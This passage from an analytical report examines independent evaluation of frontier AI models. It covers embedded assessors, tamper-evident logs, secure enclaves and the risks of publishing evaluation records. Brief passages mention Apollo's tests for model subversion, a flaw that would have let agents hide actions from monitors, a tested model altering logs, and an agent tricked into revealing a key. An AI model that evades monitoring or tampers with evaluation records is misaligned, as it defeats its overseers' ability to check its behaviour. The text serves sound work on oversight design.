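OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of training and test attempts, and monitoring records, none of which could be produced by testing a finished model. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

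Apollo Research's investigation of subversion will test four claims: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. Readers of the reports will be able to compare each verdict with a specific claim. But this design lets a company avoid making claims it expects evaluators to refute, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria.

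Researchers complained at once that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

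The critics are right if the standard is parity with employees. An OpenAI researcher doing the same work could presumably message a colleague without permission. The missing conversations may matter less for a question about one training run, because most of the evidence is in files that METR can sample. They matter more for Apollo's third claim, since staff may remember an odd incident that no monitor flagged. Under the agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest.

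### Trusting the evaluator

With embedded assessment, the public has to trust an evaluator, where previously it had to trust the company. This is an improvement as long as the evaluator has less to gain than the company from a good result, but outsiders still cannot check the evidence. If Rein misread a transcript at Anthropic, no outsider could discover the error, and neither could most of his colleagues at METR.

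Records inside a company can also be faulty. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Evaluators on site are more likely to notice such gaps, because they can ask how the company built a dataset and request a fuller one, as METR and Redwood did. They can't do much about a gap that nobody at the company knows of.

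A second evaluator is the most direct remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with company staff. A second evaluator can test a particular finding only by reading the same records as the first. The first report should identify the files behind each conclusion, even if outsiders can't open them, and the developer should preserve those files until the second evaluator has finished. OpenAI's four groups are mostly studying different questions, which widens coverage but gives readers few chances to compare two opinions on the same evidence.

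Companies also have few evaluators to choose from. METR carried out the pilot at Anthropic, took part in both summer exercises at OpenAI, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and is one of OpenAI's four new assessors. It has the most experience, and comparing companies is easier when the same people have examined each. But any blind spot in METR's methods would affect what the public knows about both companies.

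Long proximity creates a different danger. Evaluators who spend a year in a developer's office make friends there, may hope to work there, and need the company's goodwill for the next assessment. None of them has to be dishonest for a report to become gentler. Charnock and colleagues still favour a continuous presence, since a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits, and they propose several safeguards:

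- Evaluators could rotate between assessments, as nuclear inspectors do, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.
- They could wait before taking a job with the developer they assessed. Some senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year restriction of this kind.
- They could disclose financial, professional and personal ties. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to excluding everyone with a past connection, because so few people have the skills.
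- Colleagues who do not work at the developer could periodically review the findings.

Review by colleagues at the evaluator's home office takes little effort, but confidentiality restrictions can prevent it from working. A colleague who receives only a redacted report, as some METR staff did after the Anthropic pilot, can question the reasoning but not the evidence. The agreement should let at least one of these colleagues read the records at the company.

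An evaluator's financial ties to developers also matter. The forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as independent assurance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such relationships and to work on standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

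A developer that invites evaluators only when it feels ready will get better results than it deserves. Continuous access removes most of this advantage. Where evaluators can't maintain it, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents, and they discuss unannounced visits like those food and nuclear inspectors make. Surprise visits would be expensive at an AI company, which has to vet people and prepare equipment first. The developer could reduce the cost by vetting a team in advance, so that only the date is a surprise.

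Evaluators need a way to escalate their concerns if the company ignores them. METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no agreed procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee accountable for the response, sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually allowing evaluators to take the most serious ones to a government body. Officials would need to see the evidence for such a complaint, so the agreement should specify in advance which records the evaluator may show them.

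## The case for cryptographic proof and secure hardware

An official who receives audit records months after a test needs to know that nobody has altered them. The evaluator or the developer that held the files could vouch for them, but both may have a stake in what they show. Supporters of a technical approach want to replace some of this trust with proof. Cryptography can show that a log hasn't changed since a certain date, and secure hardware can run a secret test on a secret model without revealing either one to the other's owner.

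The usual alternative to cryptographic proof and secure hardware is an intermediary that both sides trust. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that such intermediaries are hard to find, because an organisation that knows a field well enough to handle its secrets usually works in that field and has a conflict of interest. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds privacy software, so it has its own interest in this argument, but AI evaluation does rely on very few organisations.

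Some supporters do not expect technology to be enough on its own. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend secure hardware alongside confidentiality agreements and physical safeguards such as onsite work.

### Hashing a log

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

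In the 300-attempt example, the evaluator could give an outsider the hash of each log on the day of the test and keep the logs private. A regulator who later receives log 17 can recompute its hash and compare it with the one the outsider holds. If the hashes match, the log is the same file the evaluator had that day. The check would detect a score that someone later changed directly in the file, bypassing Inspect's editing function.

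A short, predictable record can be guessed from its hash. Someone who suspects that it reads "task 17, attempt 2, fail" can hash those words and see whether the result matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. Recipients also have to hash the original file, because a copy converted for another tool has a different hash even if the transcript's wording is unchanged.

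### Chaining the hashes

Separate hashes protect individual logs, but someone who controls the list of hashes can delete an entry or change the order. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what AI agents do, uses a chain of this kind. In simplified form, its formula is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is record number i, and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The last hash, h₃₀₀, therefore depends on all 300 logs and on their order.

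If someone changes the score in log 17, h₁₇ and every hash after it change too. An outsider who kept the original h₃₀₀ will see that it no longer matches the chain's last hash. However, a person who controls the whole chain can change log 17 and recalculate the hashes in moments, so the chain is useful only if the last hash is stored where that person can't alter it.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents' work, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's research on dating documents. Schneier and Kelsey later designed a scheme to protect a log's existing entries if an attacker takes over the computer that keeps it. The computer replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over at entry 200 can falsify later entries but can't convincingly rewrite the first 199.

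A chain still allows honest corrections. When the reviewer in the example changes 30 scores, the evaluator adds 30 new entries, numbered 301 to 330, and leaves the first 300 unchanged.

The drawback of the simplest kind of chain is that the evaluator can't prove something about one log without disclosing every later log. To check log 17 against h₃₀₀, a reader also needs the 283 logs after it, which could include the six sensitive transcripts.

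### One value for all 300 logs

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many logs into a single value, called the root, by hashing them in pairs. With four logs, A to D, the evaluator first hashes each log. The evaluator then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. Finally, the evaluator joins those two results and hashes once more to get the root, which depends on all four logs.

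To prove that log C is in the tree, the evaluator gives the reader C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines that hash with the other two values in order, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was in the tree, and the reader has learned nothing about what the other three logs contain.

With 300 logs, the number of hashes falls at each level from 300 to 150, 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. In the variant that *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes, when a level has an odd number of hashes, the leftover hash moves up unchanged. The evaluator publishes the final hash, which commits it to all 300 logs. To check that a given log is among them, a reader works up through nine levels and needs at most one hash from the evaluator at each, so the proof needs at most nine hashes,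 or 288 bytes with SHA-256.

The proof for n logs needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of logs adds only one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs 3 KB of proof. Proofs would therefore stay small even for an evaluation with millions of agent actions.

The best-known use of Merkle trees for this purpose is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) sets out the standard. Someone who kept an old root can ask for a short proof that the current log still contains every entry in the old one. In the example, the evaluator could publish one root after the 300 attempts and a second after adding the 30 corrections, then prove that the original 300 entries are still there. If an operator can't produce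 a proof for an entry it once acknowledged, that failure is evidence that the operator is at fault.

A single root also supports layered disclosure. The evaluator could release 294 logs to the public, all 300 to a government institute and the six sensitive ones to the developer, and every recipient could check their logs against the same root. The evaluator should publish the total number of logs with the root so that the public can tell six are missing.

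The same technique works inside a log. If the evaluator hashes each message separately, it can replace a dangerous passage with its hash. *Mandato* does something similar with sensitive values. Readers can confirm that the rest of the transcript is original and see where the cut is, but they can't tell from the hash whether the cut was justified.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

A root doesn't show who produced it or when. To show who produced it, the evaluator adds a digital signature made with a private key that only the evaluator holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The evaluator then can't easily disown the root unless it can plausibly claim that somebody stole the key.

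The evaluator's own clock is poor evidence of the date, because the evaluator can set it to any time. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the evaluator sends only the hash, not the logs, to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. *NovaFabric* and *Mandato* both use such timestamps. According to *Mandato*, EU law gives timestamps and seals from officially qualified providers a presumption of integrity, so in a dispute the challenger would have to show that the record was faulty. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records its values on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, so it does not depend on one authority.

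A timestamp proves that the logs existed by a certain moment, but not that they were unedited before then. An evaluator who seals 300 logs the day before publication could have spent weeks editing them. Sealing them every evening reduces that window to a day. The evaluator should also timestamp the protocol before the first attempt, because it contains the rule that determines whether the result is 30% or 33.3%.

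Evaluators must also store logs where the tested model cannot access them, as in the design Lu (2026) recommends in *Safe AI Evaluation*. Otherwise, the model could alter a log before the evaluator seals it, and the evaluator would then certify a false version as original.

Evaluators could adopt all of these measures now, because they rest on decades of research, require no cooperation from the developer and have low overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for instance, is designed to add less than a millisecond to each event it records.

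### A private test and a private model

Hashes and timestamps protect the records, but the test itself can expose secrets. An evaluator who queries a model through the developer's ordinary connection sends the developer the questions in readable form. According to Google DeepMind's own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), contracts and promises to keep no logs have long kept outside prompts confidential. An accident could still put the questions into training data, though. Handing over the model's weights instead would put the developer's most valuable property at risk.

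*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that current methods particularly neglect protection for the evaluator. For example, SecureBio gives companies only overall scores, but a company that serves the model can still see the questions.

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, offers a neutral place to run an evaluator's tests on a developer's model. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read the contents.

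Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator and a developer can use one.

1. One party rents the hardware and starts it with software that both have agreed on. Renting it confers no special power except the ability to switch it off.
2. Both parties ask the enclave for a signed report of the software it is running, and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
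4. Each party uploads its real model or test through an encrypted connection, along with the code to run it. Both review the code and approve it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The fourth step is awkward because the code can contain secrets too. A developer's code for running its model reveals how the model works, and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal what earns a high score. Trask and colleagues would let each party hide the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden code uses only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can then be sure that the hidden code won't leak data, without learning what the code does.

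### What attestation proves, and whom to trust

The signed report in the second step is called an attestation. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware to the evaluation program. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.

An evaluator makes three checks on the report. The signature has to trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, which rules out an imitation chip. The report has to contain a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, which rules out an old report. The hashes have to match those of the approved software, but this check means little unless someone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

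A plain attestation covers only the software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, as well as the score. The enclave publishes this extended attestation in a public log. A reader can then confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test without seeing the model or the questions.

All of this depends on the hardware manufacturer, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of software, which outsiders can't inspect. If it mishandled its keys or conspired with the cloud company, the guarantees would fail. The hardware design can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that exploit information leaking from the processor or interfere with its memory. They suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose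 which one to trust. This would make the result more credible, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one of the enclaves could expose them.

In the Google DeepMind pilot, the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the outside evaluator couldn't inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and say that the evaluator in one of the two tests knew about the unchecked code and accepted it. The pilot therefore protects well against the questions leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a company determined to read them.

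### What the prototypes cost

The first practical trial, in 2024, used a public model and public data in place of secret ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Schnabl and colleagues then ran three standard safety benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of the open model Llama 3.1.

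In 2026, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried a much larger open model, GLM-5.1, and extracted the model's internal states as it ran. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results for Tinfoil, the company whose platform Pour Demain used.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests to involve real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind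 saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

| Test | Model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic (2024) | GPT-2 | 28 minutes 3 seconds, including 1 minute 11 seconds for transfer and computation |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor |
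| Pour Demain (2026) | GLM-5.1 with about 744 billion parameters | 6.7% slower in ordinary use, 33.4% slower when copying internal states |
| Google DeepMind and partners (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Not reported |

Most of the expense came from the type of processor. The enclave technology that Schnabl and colleagues chose didn't support graphics processors, which run language models far more efficiently. Moving to an ordinary processor multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled that, to about 48 times what it was on a graphics processor.

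Limited memory also forced them to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. They argue that an audit of the compressed model is a valid approximation of an audit of the full one. That may be acceptable for a benchmark of toxic language, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, a 7.5-point drop would be a serious weakness because it would make the full model seem safer than it is.

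Graphics processors with built-in enclaves, like the one in the 2024 trial, avoid most of that penalty. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, similar to Pour Demain's figure for ordinary use. The graphics processor runs at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting its traffic with the main processor. Normally the main processor sends one instruction that replays a long recorded sequence of operations. Copying out the internal states requires switching off the recording, so the two processors exchange hundreds of encrypted messages for every token.

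Newer hardware won't necessarily help. Phala, a confidential computing company, found losses of 13–22% on NVIDIA's B300 for conventional models, and up to 25% for models that activate only some of their parts at a time. The chips have sped up more than the encrypted link between them.

Even a one-third slowdown is tolerable for a test that lasts a few days, and people's time is a bigger obstacle. In the 2024 trial, with everyone on the same call, moving the files and running the model took only about 4% of the time. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The largest models also pose a technical problem because they need many processors working together, and the timing of traffic between processors could leak information about the model.

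### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash, along with the model's architecture, the evaluation text and the claimed result. The weights and the model's internal calculations stay secret. An auditor can check the proof without running the model, and learns nothing about the weights except that they produce the claimed result.

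These proofs protect the model but not the test, because the developer has to run the calculation and therefore sees every question. After using a private test this way once, an evaluator would have to worry about contamination. The developer also has to commit to its weights before it sees the questions. Otherwise, it could train a copy of the model on the questions and commit to that copy. An enclave can protect both the model and the test.

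The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and the proof has to account for all of them. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. *zkLLMPoT* aims to make the proofs efficient for large language models, but running a model over a fixed text is much simpler than the hacking exercise, in which an agent makes 300 attempts using tools whose responses come from computers outside the proof.

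A less demanding option is to prove only the last step, the scoring. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a program called zk-nlp-scoring, which proves that a company calculated a benchmark score correctly without revealing the model's answers. This would expose bad arithmetic or a misreported total. It wouldn't show that the answers came from the model, so a dishonest company could have people write good answers and then prove that those answers scored well.

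### What stays unproved

None of these methods can show that a test was well chosen or fairly scored. If the 300 attempts had run in an enclave, the attestation would have certified a success rate of 40%, because the approved scoring program did count 120 successes. A reviewer found the empty files by reading transcripts, but the audit that Schnabl and colleagues designed releases only a single combined score. Evaluators who use enclaves should therefore insist on full logs. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff received the model's responses and judged them themselves. Google DeepMind, one of the parties most likely to notice a faulty question, received none. If half the questions in a secret test were as flawed as those in τ-Bench Airline, the developer could not point this out.

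Cryptography also can't show that the evaluator logged every run. An evaluator could make 600 attempts, put the 300 most striking ones in a Merkle tree and publish a valid root. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals, since it can protect only the events that reach it. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify completeness, but this can apply only to actions that passed through its own controls. A timestamped protocol that specifies 100 tasks and three attempts at each would make the extra runs harder to explain. The developer could also compare its own count of requests with the evaluator's logs. Neither measure would reveal practice runs made from another account.

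Customers can't tell from the hash of a tested model which model they are using. In the most complete solution, by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer also serves its customers from enclaves, and each reply comes with a signed statement that the model that produced it has the same hash as the audited one. A developer would have to rebuild its whole service around enclaves to offer this. Until one does, customers have to take the developer's word that they are using the audited model.

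Finally, a log may be false from the start. An evaluator could invent a transcript, hash it and have an outside authority timestamp it, and the transcript would pass every later check. Producing the log inside an enclave makes this much harder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes doing this for funding agencies that use AI to assess applications. The enclave signs the model's output before anyone can alter it, and the agency stores the signed output in a Merkle log. An outsider can then check that the approved model and instructions were used, that the output and the application are unchanged, and that the record was timestamped before any dispute.

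An evaluator could use this design for tests in which the model answers fixed questions. It would work less well for the hacking tasks, where the model attacks a server that may be outside the enclave. If someone had made that server too easy to break into, the enclave would still accurately record the break-in.

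## How much harm a disclosed record could do

An accurate record can still do harm if the wrong person reads it. Supporters of publication tend to think most logs would be harmless if published, while supporters of embedded assessment worry about the exceptions. Both groups are partly guessing, because there is little data on what happens after an evaluation record gets out.

### Four kinds of harm

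A released record could help an attacker, contaminate a test, reveal a trade secret or expose someone's personal data. These harms affect different people and last for different lengths of time.

How much a disclosed record helps an attacker depends on what they could have worked out without it. In the 300-attempt example, the six sensitive transcripts might save an attacker days of trial and error if the safeguards are strong, or an hour if they are weak. A transcript can contain both a way around a safeguard and the dangerous answer the model gave. The workaround loses most of its value once the developer blocks it, but instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous even after the fix.

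Contamination needs no attacker. It misleads everyone who relies on later scores, including the developer, and the evaluator has to pay for new questions.

Trade secrets matter mainly to the developer and its rivals. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. An outside evaluator's logs contain much less proprietary information. A rival could in principle train its own model on the logged outputs, a practice called distillation, but it would need a great many of them, so 300 transcripts would probably be of little use. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying.

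Personal data can end up in a log by accident. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The logs of such runs may contain data the model found there. If each case was a single run, a spot check of 1,000 random logs would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. An evaluator who plans to publish agent logs therefore has to search all of them for real names, addresses and credentials.

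### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most systematic attempt to rate these dangers. They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025, with input from 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project. The matrix sets seven types of access to a closed model against a list of security risks, and one row covers evaluation data and results.

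| Risk | Rating | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods could get out |
| Jailbreaks | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Results reveal what the model can do and where its development is heading |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Someone could steal the credentials for evaluation systems |
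| Model manipulation (altering the model itself) | Low | Same as for capability reconstruction |
| Weaponisation (using the model's abilities to do real harm) | Low | Threat models, which describe likely attacks, could help attackers choose targets |

The ratings describe how much a type of access contributes to a risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely the harm is or how much damage it would do, so the high rating for accidental exposure means little more than that people who hold sensitive findings can leak them.

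Hurel and colleagues place evaluation data among the types of access with the lowest overall risk. The highest-risk type is permission to change a model's internals, because someone who has it can remove the safeguards directly, which a transcript doesn't allow. But they also say that evaluation data enables further attacks, since it can show an intruder which defences have already failed and therefore where to attack.

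These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as "indicative rather than conclusive". Elsewhere in the matrix, citations mark the risks that research or a known incident supports, but the row on evaluation data has none. The row also has a single set of ratings for everything from a table of 300 scores to the six transcripts that expose a weakness, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which of those files to publish. Google's support is a reason for some caution, because developers benefit when outsiders accept tight controls, but the participants also included people from METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, who benefit from generous access.

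### Leaks so far

There are few publicly documented leaks from AI evaluators, and in none of the cases below did an attacker use a leaked evaluation transcript. The true number of leaks is probably higher, since Hurel and colleagues note that public disclosure of incidents involving frontier models remains limited.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the most relevant case, a near miss at METR. METR runs a public website where people can read selected transcripts. A bug in the site could have let visitors query its database and reach unpublished evaluation data. METR had also loaded sensitive model data into that database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR took the interface offline and paid a reward. Attackers had probed the same part of the site but don't appear to have found the bug.

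The transcripts METR chose to publish did no harm. The danger came from keeping records it had not published where they could be accessed through a public website. METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems.

METR's stolen access key was a more ordinary failure. A researcher had put an AI agent on a server whose login check silently stopped working. An attacker got the agent to reveal the key and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. METR struggled to distinguish the attacker's usage from its own because its researchers routinely generate heavy traffic. Even a record designed for public scrutiny can help an attacker find a target. METR suspects that this attacker found the server by searching Certificate Transparency's public certificate logs for new sites whose names suggested AI agents.

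In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, but members of a private online group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. One of them had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps developers train models, had revealed the format of the web addresses Anthropic used for earlier models, and the group used that format to guess the new model's address.

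The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond a contractor's systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The leak gave access to a model, so the case is weak evidence about transcripts, but it is better evidence for the idea of an enabler. The format of a web address looks harmless, and an evaluator might well leave an address in a published log.

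The Mercor breach exposed personal data and may have exposed developers' training methods. Meta suspended its work with the company, and a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor is a data contractor, but some evaluators hold comparable material about developers. Hurel and colleagues' examples of exposure are also indirect. In 2023, for instance, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

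Test questions can also leak on their way to a model, before anyone has a log to publish. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services over five months. He planted fake credentials and unique web addresses in them, so any use of one would show that someone had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence of break-ins at three or more hosting providers. Some of the stolen keys were used within hours.

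Moore also traced visits to his secret addresses to the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the visits followed more than half of the requests he sent to its models between July and October, and about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. An evaluator who relied on such a setting could leak a private test without knowing it. The worst problems involved resellers and smaller hosts, and Moore advises people who can't run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider.

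In most of these cases somebody mishandled a credential, a server or a prompt, so the cases are a much stronger argument for better security at evaluators than for keeping transcripts secret. However, evaluators rarely publish their most dangerous transcripts, so the lack of documented harm from publication doesn't show that publishing them would be safe.

### Attacks and repairs after disclosure

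In software security, publishing a weakness can speed up its repair but also attract attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied 18 flaws that attackers were already exploiting in secret. After disclosure, attacks using these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times.

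The two findings are compatible because publication both puts pressure on the vendor and informs attackers. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how soon users are protected, which is why, under coordinated disclosure, the vendor is told before the public.

The evidence applies best to the ordinary software around a model, where programmers can fix the kind of flaw that METR and Redwood found in their summer exercise at OpenAI. Agents could have exploited that flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

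A weakness in a model's behaviour can be harder to fix than a software flaw, because a developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave others open. Publishing the weakness could therefore keep helping attackers long after a software flaw would have been fixed. Publication may also put pressure on a developer that has no complete fix.

Many attacks on published software flaws succeed because customers haven't installed the patch. AI developers that run their models on their own servers have an advantage over software vendors here. They can update a model for everyone at once, so even a partial fix takes effect immediately. They can't do this for models that people have downloaded.

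Evaluators should adjust the embargo periods used in software security before adopting them. A software-style embargo suits a flaw in a monitoring system. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, evaluators should wait to publish until the jailbreak has been retested, including in reworded versions, or a fixed time limit has passed. For a downloadable model, waiting gives users time to add their own filters but doesn't make the transcript safe. Evaluators should always leave dangerous instructions that the model produced out of the public version, because no repair makes them harmless.

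### What contamination does to a test

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 old software bugs discussed earlier, provides much better evidence on contamination. OpenAI, which helped create it, audited it in February 2026. The company became suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that the task description never mentioned. In its chain of thought, the model recalled roughly which later release had introduced that setting.

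To assess the extent of the problem, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and official fix, and had 15 turns to get task details from the other models. A judge model graded how much new information each reply contained. For the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

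All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If success on all of them came from memory, the effect would be about as large as the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

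In the same audit, OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed most closely had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. This is not a contamination rate, and OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because a model often failed them. The faults still helped reveal contamination, because a model that passes a test requiring an unstated detail has probably seen the answer. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

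The log of a successful attempt contains a question and a working answer, so future models could learn the answer from a published log. The risk is greatest for a private test, because the log may be the first public copy. Another log adds little risk for SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from open-source projects whose answers were public before the benchmark existed. The audit doesn't show that published evaluation logs caused any contamination.

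Secrecy also has a drawback, because fewer people can check a fully secret test for faults. After its audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because it found fewer signs of contamination there. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI found the faults by examining the tasks, models' attempts at them, and records of why those attempts failed.

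### Held-back questions, canary strings and encrypted logs

Evaluators have several ways to publish some records without revealing the whole test. The most dependable is to withhold questions, since a model can't memorise questions it was never trained on. ISED thinks impartial outside bodies are well suited to keeping these questions and running the tests. If these bodies test a model over an ordinary connection, the developer's servers still receive the questions. Secure hardware could prevent this.

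A held-back set can also reveal contamination in the published set, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a model would get 80% of either set right without having seen any of the questions. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n₁ + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n₂)

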